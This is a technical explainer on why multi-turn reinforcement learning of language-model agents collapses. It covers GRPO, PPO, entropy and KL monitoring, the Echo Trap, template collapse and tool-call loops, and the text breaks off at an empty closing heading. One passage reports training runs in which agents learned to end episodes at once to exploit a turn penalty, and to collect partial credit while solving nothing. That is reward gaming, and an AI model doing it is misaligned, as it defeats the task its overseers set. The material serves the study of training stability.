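# Training collapse and instability in multi-turn reinforcement learning of language-model agents

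## How language-model agents are trained over many turns

In reinforcement learning, a system acts and receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring actions more likely. The simplest case for a language model is a single exchange. For example, the model reads a maths problem and writes a solution, and a program checks the final number. Multi-turn reinforcement learning trains agents, which are language models that call tools (such as a search engine, code interpreter, or web browser), read the results, and continue until they give an answer or reach the length limit.

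An *episode* is one attempt at a task, from the first prompt to the final answer or a cut-off. Its *trajectory* is the full text of the model's output and the tool's replies, in order. A *turn* is one stretch of model output followed by one tool reply. The *policy* is the model, seen as a rule that gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability. A *rollout* samples episodes from the current policy to get training data.

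*Deep Research* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research agents, reports that the two standard algorithms, PPO and GRPO, are stable on single exchanges but often become unstable over many turns. The reward drops gradually or suddenly, responses become invalid, and the updates to the model become extremely large.

### One question, several attempts

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained small open models (Qwen2.5, mostly with 3 or 7 billion parameters) to answer questions using a search engine over Wikipedia. One example question asks for the city and state where the singer behind a women's fragrance called Curious was born. The prompt tells the model to put its reasoning, search queries and answer between different pairs of tags. The model writes until it produces the closing tag of a query or an answer. After a query, the surrounding software runs the search,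 adds the top three passages to the text and lets the model continue. If the model has produced neither a query nor an answer, the software inserts a line saying that the action was wrong and that the model will rethink. The episode ends when the model gives an answer or has taken four actions.

The trained model searched for the fragrance and found Britney Spears, then searched for her birthplace and found McComb, Mississippi. Its third search, for McComb's location, was unnecessary. It answered correctly with its fourth action, the last it was allowed. If it had searched again instead, the episode would have ended without an answer.

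The reward is 1 if the answer matches the reference string and 0 otherwise. It gives no credit for a good query, and answering "McComb" without the state scores 0, the same as answering with a wrong city such as "Houston".

A training step does this several times for each of many questions. The episodes that start from the same prompt form a *group*. Jin and colleagues used groups of five in their GRPO runs. *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study of small agents on puzzle and shopping tasks, sampled sixteen attempts at each of eight prompts. Because sampling is random, the attempts differ, and some succeed where others fail. The algorithm compares their scores, adjusts the model's weights, and samples new episodes from the adjusted model.

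### From rewards to advantages

The comparison yields an *advantage* for each episode: how much better it scored than a baseline. A positive advantage makes the episode's tokens more likely, a negative one makes them less likely. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), uses the group itself as the baseline:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of episode $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards of the $G$ episodes in the group. Every token the model wrote in episode $i$ gets the same $\hat A_i$.

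If two of eight attempts at the fragrance question succeed, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each success gets $(1-0.25)/0.433 \approx +1.73$ and each failure gets $(0-0.25)/0.433 \approx -0.58$. The needless third search therefore gets +1.73 on every token, the same as the query that found the singer. If a failed episode found the singer with its first query but then answered incorrectly, that good query still gets −0.58.

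Rare successes weigh more. With one success in eight, the figures become +2.65 and −0.38. If all eight attempts succeed, or all eight fail, every difference from the mean is zero and the group gives the update nothing to work with. (Shi and colleagues write the formula with a small constant in the denominator, which avoids a division by zero.)

### The clipped update

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced the rule that both PPO and GRPO use to turn advantages into a change of the weights. The algorithm adjusts the weights $\theta$ so as to increase

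$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t\,\hat A_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big],\qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

In this formula, $a_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $s_t$ is all the text before it. $\pi_\theta$ is the policy being updated, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that sampled the episode. The *importance ratio* $\rho_t$ is the token's probability under $\pi_\theta$ divided by its probability under $\pi_{\text{old}}$, so it equals 1 until an update changes the token's probability. $\hat A_t$ is the token's advantage, $\mathbb{E}_t$ is an average over the tokens in the batch, and the clip function keeps the ratio within $\epsilon$ of 1. Jin and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.2, which limits the clipped ratio to between 0.8 and 1.2.

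Suppose a token had probability 0.10 at sampling and now has 0.13, a ratio of 1.3. In a successful episode from the example (+1.73), the unclipped term is 2.25 and the clipped term is 2.08. The minimum is the clipped term, which stays constant as the ratio rises, so the token gets no further push upward. In a failed episode (−0.58), the two terms are −0.75 and −0.69, and the minimum is the unclipped term. The token is therefore still pushed back down, with no limit on the size of the push. Schulman and colleagues designed the rule to ignore a change in the ratio when it would make the objective look better and to count it when it makes the objective worse.

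If the sampling and training software compute the same probabilities, the ratio starts at 1 and changes only as updates accumulate on the same batch. *DeepSeekMath* made a single update per batch. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which trained a single-turn reasoning model, split each rollout of 8,192 outputs into sixteen minibatches, so the weights had already changed fifteen times since sampling when it reached the last one.

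The original PPO experiments tested the effect of clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. With clipping at 0.2, the average score was 0.82. With neither clipping nor a penalty, the same objective averaged −0.39, because training on one task left the policy far worse than random. The policies were networks with two hidden layers of 64 units, so I would treat the results only as a warning for language models.

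### What a critic adds

PPO and GRPO compute the advantage differently. PPO trains a second network, the *critic* or value model, to predict the reward still to come from any point in an episode. With Jin and colleagues' settings, a token's advantage is essentially the final reward minus the critic's prediction at that token.

Suppose the critic predicts 0.25 from the fragrance question alone and 0.70 once the text contains Britney Spears's name. In a successful episode, the tokens of the first query get +0.75 and the tokens just after the name get +0.30. In a failed episode, they get −0.25 and −0.70, so the larger penalty goes to the tokens after the model found the singer's name. GRPO can't penalize those tokens more because it assigns one advantage to every token in an episode.

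The critic takes up memory because it is often about as large as the policy. It is also hard to train because, as *DeepSeekMath* points out, usually only the last token receives a reward, yet the critic has to be accurate at every token. Removing the critic makes the advantage estimates noisier. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) puts the noise in GRPO's advantage on the order of $1/\sqrt{G}$, where $G$ is the group size, so halving the noise requires a group four times as large.

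Jin and colleagues trained models with both PPO and GRPO. GRPO learned faster, since PPO's critic needs some warm-up before it is useful, but GRPO's reward collapsed after many steps while PPO's remained stable. The test scores barely reflect this difference. Averaged over seven question sets, PPO scored much higher than GRPO with the 7-billion-parameter base model (0.431 against 0.350) and slightly lower in the other three comparisons. When a run diverged, however, Jin and colleagues went back to the last stable checkpoint, which is a sensible way to get a usable model but makes final scores a poor measure of training stability.

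A critic does not always make training more stable. Wang and colleagues found that PPO, which uses a critic, was more stable than GRPO, which does not, on two of their tasks, but GRPO was more stable on Frozen Lake, a grid puzzle in which moves have random outcomes. They suspect that this randomness makes values too hard for the critic to estimate.

### Tool output stays in the context and out of the loss

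A large part of a search trajectory is text that the model did not write. The clipped rule makes no sense for those tokens, because the policy never chose them. If the update included them, a success would train the model to recite Wikipedia passages and a failure would train it away from them. Trainers therefore use *loss masking*, which leaves chosen tokens out of the update. With a mask, GRPO gives each episode $i$ the value

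$$J_i(\theta)=\frac{\sum_t m_{i,t}\,C_{i,t}}{\sum_t m_{i,t}}-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where $m_{i,t}$ is 1 if the model wrote token $t$ of episode $i$ and 0 if a tool supplied it, and $C_{i,t}$ is the clipped term from the previous formula (the minimum of the two products) for that token, with $\hat A_i$ as its advantage. The full objective is the average of $J_i$ over the $G$ episodes of each group and over all prompts. The term $\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is a charge for drifting away from a reference model.

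Jin and colleagues compared PPO training with and without the mask. With the 7-billion-parameter base model, the average score was 0.431 with masking and 0.343 without, and masking scored higher on all seven question sets. With the 3-billion-parameter model, the gap was smaller (0.303 against 0.262), and masking scored slightly lower on two sets. Whether a token is masked depends on who wrote it, whatever its content. For example, *R-Search* (2025) masks retrieved documents but keeps in the loss the evidence that the model writes out from them.

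The mask removes tool tokens from the sum, but they remain in $s_t$. When the model writes its second query, every probability therefore depends on the passages above it. This lets the model use what it has found, but it can also cause problems. Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleTIR*, trained models to solve maths problems with a Python interpreter and plotted token probabilities through one failing episode. The model assigned high probability to its own text in the first turn, but its text had improbable stretches in the second and third turns and was nonsense by the fourth. They attribute this to tool output that looks unlike the text the model learned from in pretraining. A single episode cannot establish that cause, but it does show that masking alone does not protect the later turns.

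### KL penalty, entropy and gradient norm

The *KL penalty* punishes the policy for moving away from a reference model, usually a copy from the start of training. KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. *DeepSeekMath* estimates it at each token as

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-1$$

which is zero when the two models agree on the token and positive otherwise. If training has doubled a token's probability, the estimate is about 0.19. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price: 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*, only 0.001 in *Search-R1* and *DeepSeek-R1*. At 0.001 the policy has to drift a long way before the penalty weighs much against advantages near 1. *DeepSeek-R1* also replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty there limited the speed of drift more than the total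 distance. Some trainers do without it, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) simply leaves the term out.

The KL penalty and the clip are easy to confuse because both restrain changes to the policy. The clip compares the current policy with the version that sampled the current batch, perhaps a few updates ago, while the KL penalty compares it with a reference policy that may be hundreds of steps old.

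*Entropy* measures how spread out the next-token probabilities are: $H=-\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)$, summed over all possible tokens $a$. It is 0.69 for two equally likely tokens and 0.06 for a nearly deterministic 99-to-1 split. An *entropy bonus* adds a small multiple of $H$ to the objective so that the policy keeps trying alternatives. Wang and colleagues multiplied $H$ by 0.001.

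The *gradient* is a vector that lists how much the objective would change for a small change in each weight. The *gradient norm* is the vector's length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and indicates how strongly one batch influences the model's weights. A sudden spike in the norm often means that a few tokens dominate the update.

### What many turns add

Multi-turn training differs from single-turn training in more than length. *DeepSeek-R1* allowed single-turn outputs of 32,768 tokens, eight times the whole context in *Search-R1*, but the policy wrote every token. *Turn-PPO* (2025) treats the single-turn case as a bandit problem (one choice, one payoff) and the agent's case as a chain of decisions with environment responses between them. Because the agent does not fully control those responses, rewards vary more from sample to sample and advantage estimates become less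 reliable.

The agent usually still receives only one reward per episode. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026) defines the agent's state as the prompt plus every tool call and output so far, and gives a single reward of 0 or 1 at the end. *SAPO* (2026) likewise describes agent feedback as often sparse and delayed. For the fragrance question, that single reward has to cover four decisions. Shi and colleagues cite a search system with episodes of more than 40 turns and 150,000 tokens. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) notes that working out which decision earned the reward gets harder as episodes lengthen.

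Episodes also differ in length, which changes how much each token counts in the objective. The GRPO formula above averages over the model's tokens within each episode, so a failed episode of 2,000 tokens has the same total weight as one of 200 tokens with the same advantage, and each of its tokens has a tenth of the weight.

The context limit also restricts how many turns an agent can take. *Search-R1* allowed 4,096 tokens in all, with up to 500 per response and 500 per retrieval, so four full turns would leave only 96 tokens for the prompt. An agent that reaches such a limit before answering scores 0 however well it was doing, unless the trainer treats truncated episodes separately. Another option is to shorten the history as it grows. *Agent-R1* (2025) supports this with a rule that can append, summarise or reorganise earlier turns before the next one begins, so the model's input need not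 be a plain transcript.

Xue and colleagues made the most direct comparison of single-turn and multi-turn training. Training ran smoothly with a single response per problem, but the multi-turn equivalent collapsed with recurring gradient spikes. Wang and colleagues also saw collapse on a single-turn task, a two-armed gamble they call Bandit, so having many turns may not be the only cause.

### Collapse and convergence

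*Collapse* is a lasting loss of task performance, or of useful variety in behaviour, during training. *Convergence* means that performance levels off at a good level and stays there. The two are easy to confuse because the policy narrows in both. A model that has learned a task writes much the same good solution each time, so its entropy and the reward variance within a group both fall. With rewards of 0 and 1 and a success rate $p$, the standard deviation of the reward is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 0.3 at success rates of both 90% and 10%.

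Wang and colleagues logged the spread of rewards and the entropy during runs that ended badly. On Frozen Lake with PPO, the spread dropped sharply at step 40, while performance was near its best, and the average reward collapsed only around step 90. On Bandit with PPO, the spread reached its low near step 70, but the reward kept rising to a peak at about step 120. They interpret the drop as an early sign of convergence in one part of the paper and as a warning of collapse in another, and their curves support both interpretations. The shape of the entropy curve is a little more informative. Entropy declined steadily in the runs that went well, while fast rises or erratic swings tended to accompany the collapse into repeated reasoning that they call the Echo Trap.

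Neither curve is conclusive unless researchers also check the reward, preferably on held-out tasks, and read samples from different prompts to see whether the answers still differ where they should. The length of the run also matters, because the Frozen Lake run would have appeared to converge if it had been stopped at step 80.

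## Signs that a training run is collapsing

Reward and entropy curves can look alike in a collapsing run and a converging one, so trainers log other quantities too. Wang and colleagues tracked success rate, entropy, the spread of rewards within a group, response length and gradient norm. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a self-published field guide based on training runs with one or a few GPUs, adds the KL divergence from the reference model and the share of outputs that the surrounding software can't parse. For agents that use tools, trainers should also count the turns per episode and the repeated tool calls. They should log all of these from step 0, because most are hard to interpret without the same run's earlier values.

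### The RAGEN experiments

Wang and colleagues trained an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters on three puzzles for up to 200 steps, where a step is one round of sampling and updating. They trained the 3-billion-parameter version on WebShop, a simulated online shop, for 100 steps. In each step, they sampled sixteen episodes for each of eight prompts, or 128 in total, with at most five turns and ten actions per episode. They ran both PPO and GRPO on every task and subtracted 0.1 from the reward when a response was badly formatted. They tested on 256 fixed prompts per task.

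In Bandit, the model picks one of two named arms. The safe arm always gives a reward of 0.15. The risky arm gives 1 a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of 0.25. In Sokoban, the model must push a box onto a target, and because it can't pull the box back, one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In Frozen Lake, a move goes in the intended direction only one time in three, and the model gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for anything else.

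### The Echo Trap

Before training, the model's reasoning about two bandit arms called Dragon and Phoenix varied from sample to sample. One response described Dragon as "associated with patience, strength, and reliability" and Phoenix as fast and creative. Another guessed that Phoenix would give a higher average reward. By step 150, the responses were nearly identical. One began "My initial intention is to pick arm Dragon", another repeated that sentence almost word for word, and a third mentioned having analysed both arms but contained no analysis.

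Wang and colleagues call this the *Echo Trap*, in which the policy collapses into repeating reasoning patterns that once earned a reward. This probably happens because GRPO reinforces every phrase in a successful episode equally, including those that contributed nothing. Those phrases then appear in more of the next batch, and so in more of its successes, while alternatives become rare. Rewarding only the outcome does little to stop this. In one Sokoban episode, the model wrote that it needed to push the target, which doesn't move, but two turns later it got the box into place and received the reward. Shi and colleagues also blame rewards that can't distinguish a lucky success from sound reasoning. Wang and colleagues write more cautiously that training "may have over-amplified" shortcuts the model already had.

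Dragon is the risky arm, so the repeated answer in the Bandit sample is correct, but the model has lost the reasoning that led to it. That loss matters once the names change. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues used the stabilised version of their trainer to train models on one pair of names, then tested them on another. Models that reasoned before answering chose correctly every time, while models trained to answer directly did so 81% of the time.

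The reasoning also gets shorter. In Bandit it shrank from 66 tokens to 18 over 200 steps, and in Sokoban from 307 to 90. It shrank less, from 69 to 31, in a version of Bandit where the names point to the wrong arm. Shorter reasoning is weak evidence of collapse by itself, because a model that has learned an easy task needs fewer words. It is more worrying when the task still requires the model to compare options but the reasoning no longer includes a comparison.

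### Which signal comes first

Wang and colleagues report when each signal changed. They give the gradient spikes by task, without naming the algorithm. The reward columns below are for PPO.

| Task | Reward spread | Average reward | First gradient spikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | drops sharply at step 40 | collapses at step 90 | about step 90 |
| Bandit | reaches its low near step 70 | peaks near step 120 | about step 170 |
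| Sokoban | falls near step 10 | falls near step 10 | about step 110 |

The spread gave a clear early warning only in Frozen Lake, where it dropped fifty steps before the reward did. In Sokoban the two fell together, so monitoring the spread would not have detected the collapse any earlier than monitoring the reward.

Bandit's reward spread is harder to interpret because of the task's payoffs. A policy that always picks the safe arm gets 0.15 every time, so its reward spread is zero, while one that always picks the risky arm has a spread of $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.43$. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that first learns to take the safe reward and later shifts to the risky arm. The low spread at step 70 may be the first stage of ordinary learning, which would explain why the reward kept rising for another fifty steps. It helps to work out the best policy's spread on a task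 before treating a low spread as a warning.

The gradient norm is a late signal in all three tasks. In Frozen Lake it spiked as the reward collapsed, and in Bandit it spiked fifty steps after the reward peaked. Wang and colleagues found that recovery was unlikely once the spikes appeared, because even small weight changes could then shift the loss drastically. A spike is therefore a good reason to stop and inspect a run. Trainers usually clip the gradient to a maximum norm (Verma suggests 1.0). They should log the norm before clipping, because the clipped norm never exceeds that maximum.

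Training on WebShop did not collapse with either algorithm. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the model's existing knowledge of language and its high initial reward. But the WebShop runs also used a larger model and stopped at step 100, when the reward in the PPO run on Bandit was still climbing. A longer run might have collapsed too.

According to Verma, warning signs usually appear 30 to 100 steps before the reward visibly collapses. That range fits Frozen Lake but not Sokoban. It comes from one practitioner's experience and doesn't apply directly to other setups, where a step can involve far more data or larger updates.

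### Why entropy falls in one collapse and rises in another

Verma trained several versions of a search agent with about 4 billion parameters. In the first version, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. The attempts within each group became alike, so their rewards did too, and the agent stopped improving. The run didn't crash, and the reward could still look acceptable.

Entropy falls because raising the probability of successful tokens lowers the probability of all others, so later samples contain fewer alternatives to reinforce. Verma added an entropy bonus in the next two versions to counter this. Entropy still collapsed when the bonus was small, but when it was large, entropy exploded and the agent produced incoherent text, because the bonus rewards uncertainty whether or not the output makes sense.

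Entropy can rise even when the entropy bonus is small. Wang and colleagues kept the bonus small throughout their GRPO runs on Bandit and Sokoban, yet entropy still rose or swung erratically. Penalties can contribute to this. If a failed episode contains a token to which the model had assigned high probability, the update moves probability from that token to many others, which flattens the distribution. Whether entropy rises or falls therefore depends on which effect is stronger, and either direction can end in a useless policy.

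A single entropy threshold is misleading. Verma suggests intervening when entropy stays below 0.10 for about ten consecutive steps, though he presents the number as a starting point. This alarm would miss an entropy explosion, and it can go off in a healthy run because average entropy depends on how much of the output is routine. Suppose an agent writes 100 tokens in a turn. Ninety-five are tags, brackets and standard wording with an entropy of 0.02 each, and five are real choices, such as which name to search for, with an entropy of 1.5 each. The average is 0.094, below the threshold, although each real choice is still as open as one between four or five equally likely options.

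Starting entropy levels also differ. Verma's search agent began at 0.188, while his general description of entropy collapse starts from about 0.4. A more useful alarm would track both rises and falls from the run's own early values on a fixed set of prompts. It should average entropy over the tokens the model wrote, excluding tool output.

Even that would miss some failures, such as template collapse, in which the reasoning can stay varied after it has stopped depending on the task. *RAGEN-2* (2026), a follow-up study, found only a weak correlation (−0.14) between reward variance and entropy.

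### Episodes that grow or shrink

A rising turn count can be a sign that a run is failing, even while its test score is improving. *EvoTrainer* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent to plan and diagnose training runs, including some for a 4-billion-parameter model that fixes bugs in software repositories. In one run, the held-out success rate rose from 29.7% at step 75 to 33.3% at step 125, while the average episode grew from about 36 turns to 76. By the end, 61% of episodes exceeded 70 turns, up from 8% at step 0, and the training reward had fallen from 0.59 to 0.45.

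The system rejected this run despite its score. The test used 77 tasks with eight attempts at each and a single training seed, so some of the 3.6-point gain may be noise, but the doubling in length is much harder to explain that way. Chen, Shi and colleagues also call this failure an Echo Trap, but they flag any episode that passes 60 turns with no reward for correctness, whether or not its reasoning repeats. They also flag episodes that end within three turns without an edit, and episodes of any length with no edit and no reward for correctness. The number of flagged episodes rose from 23 to 194. Growth in turns can have other causes, such as an agent losing its record of earlier work when the software shortens its context.

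The opposite failure appeared when the reward favoured short episodes. In two other runs, the system multiplied the correctness reward by

$$1-0.3\times\frac{\text{turns used}}{\text{turns allowed}}$$

so an episode that used every turn kept 70% of its reward. This looks like a mild incentive, but in the first run the average episode shrank from 37 turns to 7 by step 50, while the success rate slipped only from 21.3% to 18.0%. At step 150 the average was one turn, no attempt succeeded, and every group had lost its reward spread. The turn count had changed dramatically about a hundred steps before the success rate reached zero.

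The second run gave partial credit for correctness. The partial score rose from 0.83 to 0.91 while the success rate fell from 24.7% to zero. Perhaps an untouched repository already earned most of the partial credit, which would have made stopping immediately the highest-reward policy. A third run kept the partial credit but dropped the multiplier and stayed viable for hundreds of steps, which suggests that the multiplier triggered the collapse.

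### How common repeated tool calls are

Agents can also repeat actions. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) defines a loop as a tool call that repeats an earlier call with the same arguments and gets the same result. For example, an agent searched a grid for unvisited servers three times without marking the server it had found, so it got the same coordinates each time. The definition ignores differences in formatting and doesn't count a repeated call that returns something new, such as a second test run after an edit.

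Such loops are common even in models that have not collapsed. On CodeGym, a set of tasks that require many tool calls, Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of episodes with its full history available, and in 57.3% when the software summarised the history beyond 4,096 tokens. The larger Qwen3-32B looped in 38.5% of episodes with summaries. These figures come from evaluations of finished models, so they measure how often loops occur per episode, not how many training runs collapse. A loop rate of 30% at step 0 may therefore be normal for a model, and the warning sign is an increase from that starting rate.

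Agents fail more often in episodes where they loop. Across six Qwen3 and Gemini models working with shortened histories, 59.5% of looping episodes failed on average, compared with 33.4% of the others. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 48% and 12%. Part of this gap could arise because hard tasks take longer, which gives an agent more chances both to loop and to fail. Chen, Singh and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to prefer the action that had eventually broken a loop over the action that repeated it. This cut the loop rate from 57.3% to 6.1%, but success rose only from 25.1% to 25.9%. With Qwen3-32B, the same method cut loops to 12.9% and raised success from 37.7% to 44.8%. Loops therefore seem to be mostly a symptom of failure in the smaller model and at least partly a cause of it in the larger one.

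The number of loops a trainer finds depends on the rule for counting them. OpenHands, a framework for coding agents, treats an agent as stuck only when the same action returns the same result four times in a row, so it flags far fewer episodes than a rule that counts every repeat. Software that blocks duplicate calls can also hide looping, because the model may still attempt them. Qwen3-8B tried to repeat an earlier call in 71.3% of tasks with such a blocker and 69.8% without it. Trainers should therefore count the calls the model proposes as well as those the software executes.

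Loops also occur outside benchmarks. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) found that deployed agents with access to email, Discord and files fell into conversational loops that used up resources. It cites earlier work that attributes looping in reasoning models to avoiding a correct but harder action, and to attention patterns that reinforce circular reasoning.

### Matching signs to measurements

Trainers should measure malformed tool calls separately, because a model can write sensible prose while its calls stop working. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) found that training can over-amplify control tokens, the tokens that structure a call, until the calls break and performance collapses or stalls. The direct sign is a rising share of calls that the software can't parse. Some failing turns, called void turns, contain neither a complete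 call nor an answer, so trainers should count those separately.

The output can also degenerate into loops or nonsense while the reward stays flat or rises. In the runs Verma describes, this usually happens between steps 50 and 150. The KL divergence rises, and scores from a separate language model that judges quality fall. He attributes the degeneration to rewards for surface features such as length or keywords, combined with a weak KL penalty.

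| Sign in the episodes | Quantity that shows it | Harmless or separate explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| The same reasoning in every sample | Text overlap between attempts, within and across prompts; falling reward spread | The task has one correct answer, as in Bandit |
| Near-deterministic output | Falling entropy and reward spread while held-out success stalls | The policy has converged at a good level |
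| Varied but incoherent text | Rising entropy and KL divergence; falling scores from a separate judge | The policy is exploring early in training |
| Malformed tool calls | Share of calls that the software can't parse | Testing and training format the prompt differently |
| Repeated tool calls | Share of episodes with the same call and the same result | The base model already looped at this rate |
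| Longer episodes | Average turns; share of failures near the turn limit | The tasks have become harder |
| Shorter episodes | Average turns; share of episodes that end without a search or edit | The agent has become more efficient |

According to Verma, if the parsing error rate is high in testing but zero in training, the two probably use different chat templates, the rules that turn a conversation into the text the model receives. In that case, the test software needs fixing, and the policy may be fine.

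### When to call it a collapse

*Long-MDR* (2026), which trained research agents on episodes of more than 75 tool turns, treats a sustained fall in entropy as a collapse only if the outcome reward has also stopped rising. This avoids false alarms when an agent is becoming more certain and still improving. The distinction matters in long episodes, where one overconfident early choice can determine which sources the agent ever sees.

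The rule still can't distinguish collapse from convergence, because both show low entropy and a flat reward. *Long-MDR* describes premature collapse as a plateau below the reward the policy could eventually reach, but nobody knows that level during the run. A trainer needs an outside reference, such as the success rate of an earlier run on the same tasks.

The test set also has to be large enough to show a real drop. Verma calculates that at a success rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 16 percentage points either way with 36 questions and 4.4 points with 500. He learned this from his own search agent, whose best scores on two question sets fell from 66.7% and 41.7% to 55.6% and 35.0% when he moved to 500 questions each. The same calculation gives about 6 points for the 256 prompts in *RAGEN*. On a test of that size, a single drop from 50% to 46% is no evidence of collapse, but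 several consecutive readings near 35% would be.

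## Weak reward signals, template collapse and filtering by reward variance

*RAGEN-2*, released in April 2026, introduced the term *template collapse* for when a model's reasoning still varies but no longer depends on the task. The paper proposes a way to measure the collapse, an explanation for it and a remedy, which is to exclude from each update the prompts whose attempts all earned about the same reward. The remedy raised scores in most of the experiments. The explanation is less well supported, and several of the paper's own tables fit it badly.

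Most of the experiments train the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model for up to 400 steps, with eight prompts per step and sixteen attempts per prompt. The main tasks are Sokoban, Frozen Lake, the MetaMathQA maths problems, and Countdown, a single-turn puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Frozen Lake is much less random here than in the first RAGEN study, since 98% of moves go in the intended direction.

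### How steady entropy can hide the failure

Let $X$ be everything the model has read before it starts to reason in a given turn, and let $Z$ be the reasoning it then writes. A standard identity splits the variety of the reasoning into two parts:

$$H(Z)=I(X;Z)+H(Z\mid X)$$

$H(Z)$ is the variety of reasoning pooled across all tasks. $H(Z\mid X)$ is the variety that remains when the task is fixed, which is roughly what an entropy curve tracks. $I(X;Z)$ is the *mutual information*, or how much about the task can be inferred from the reasoning.

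Suppose a model faces four mazes and chooses among four equally likely reasoning texts for each, never using the same text for two mazes. Then $H(Z\mid X)=\ln 4\approx 1.39$. There are sixteen texts in all, so $H(Z)=\ln 16\approx 2.77$, and the mutual information is 1.39. Now suppose that after training, the model uses the same four equally likely generic texts, such as "I should move carefully toward the goal", for every maze. $H(Z)$ falls to 1.39, so the mutual information is zero. $H(Z\mid X)$ is still 1.39, so the entropy curve doesn't show the change.

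If both $H(Z\mid X)$ and the mutual information are low, the model writes nearly the same text every time for every task. *RAGEN-2* calls this low-entropy collapse, and it resembles the Echo Trap more closely than template collapse does. Low $H(Z\mid X)$ with high mutual information can be healthy, because a confident model may write the same text each time it sees a given maze, and that text may suit the maze.

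In the unfiltered run that *RAGEN-2* plots, entropy spiked while the mutual information fell. An alarm for rising entropy would have gone off, but it would not have shown that the reasoning had become less dependent on the task.

### Scoring each text against other prompts

Computing the mutual information exactly is infeasible because there are too many possible texts. In *Understanding Reasoning Collapse in Multi-Turn Agent Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier version of the same study, Wang, Gui and colleagues treat each reasoning text as a search query for the prompt that produced it. The search should find that prompt if the reasoning depends on the task.

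The method, called in-batch cross-scoring, takes the $P$ prompts of a training batch and the reasoning texts the model wrote for them. It computes the log-probability the model would give each text after each of the $P$ prompts, without generating any new text. The table shows invented scores for three mazes, with one ten-token text for each. A score closer to zero means the text is more probable.

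| Text written for | Healthy, under A | Healthy, under B | Healthy, under C | Collapsed, under A | Collapsed, under B | Collapsed, under C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze A | −8 | −14 | −15 | −9.0 | −8.9 | −9.1 |
| Maze B | −13 | −9 | −14 | −9.2 | −9.1 | −9.3 |
| Maze C | −15 | −13 | −7 | −8.8 | −8.7 | −8.9 |

In the healthy model, every text is most probable under its own maze, so retrieval accuracy is 100%. In the collapsed model, all three texts are most probable under maze B, so only one of the three matches is right. That 33% is equal to chance accuracy, which is $1/P$ for a batch of $P$ prompts, or 12.5% for eight prompts and 1.56% for 64.

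Retrieval accuracy does not reflect how close the scores were. A second measure takes a text's log-probability under its own prompt, subtracts the logarithm of its average probability over all prompts, and divides by the text's length. The healthy text for maze A gets $-0.80-(-0.91)\approx 0.11$, and the collapsed one gets about zero.

This difference is at most $\ln P$ divided by the length of the text in tokens, where $P$ is the number of prompts. With eight prompts, the maximum is 0.007 for a text of 307 tokens and 0.023 for one of 90, so the measure can rise just because the reasoning got shorter. *RAGEN-2* also uses a version that divides by the spread of the batch's scores and smooths the result over steps. That version has no fixed maximum, which makes its values hard to compare between studies.

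The measures seem to need extra inference, although *RAGEN-2* states that they need none. With eight prompts and sixteen texts for each, there are 1,024 scores to compute, and 896 of them pair a text with a prompt that did not produce it. Ordinary training does not use those pairs, so scoring them takes additional computation.

High scores don't guarantee good reasoning either, because a text that copies coordinates from the prompt into an irrelevant argument is still easy to match to that prompt. Two mazes that require the same plan will lower the matching accuracy even of a good model. It therefore makes sense to use a fixed set of clearly different prompts, so that changes in the score come from the model and not from the batch.

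### How well the measure tracks success

*RAGEN-2* compared runs that differed in their KL penalty, entropy bonus or filter. The strongest mutual-information measure had a rank correlation of +0.39 with success rate, while the correlations for the entropy measures ranged from −0.11 to −0.14.

A rank correlation of 0.39 accounts for only about 15% of the variation in rank. Some of that correlation may come from the filter, which tends to raise both the measure and the success rate. The entropy curve can still be informative despite entropy's low correlations, because the rank correlation will be close to zero if very low and very high entropy both hurt performance.

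A set of Sokoban runs in the study's appendix gives less reason for confidence. For each of twelve filter settings, it lists the run's peak success rate and the retrieval accuracy at that peak. The run with the highest success rate (45%) had the lowest retrieval accuracy (36%), while the one with the lowest success rate (16%) had the highest retrieval accuracy (91%) and later collapsed. Across all twelve settings, the rank correlation between success rate and retrieval accuracy is about −0.16. These runs cover only one small model on one task, and measuring at the peak misses what happened afterwards, but they show that a run with high retrieval accuracy can still be close to failing.

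Mutual information was low in some runs even though their responses were almost perfectly formatted throughout, so a format check can't replace it. In the plotted run, it also fell well before the success rate did. It works best as one of several early warnings.

### Why reasoning gets shorter

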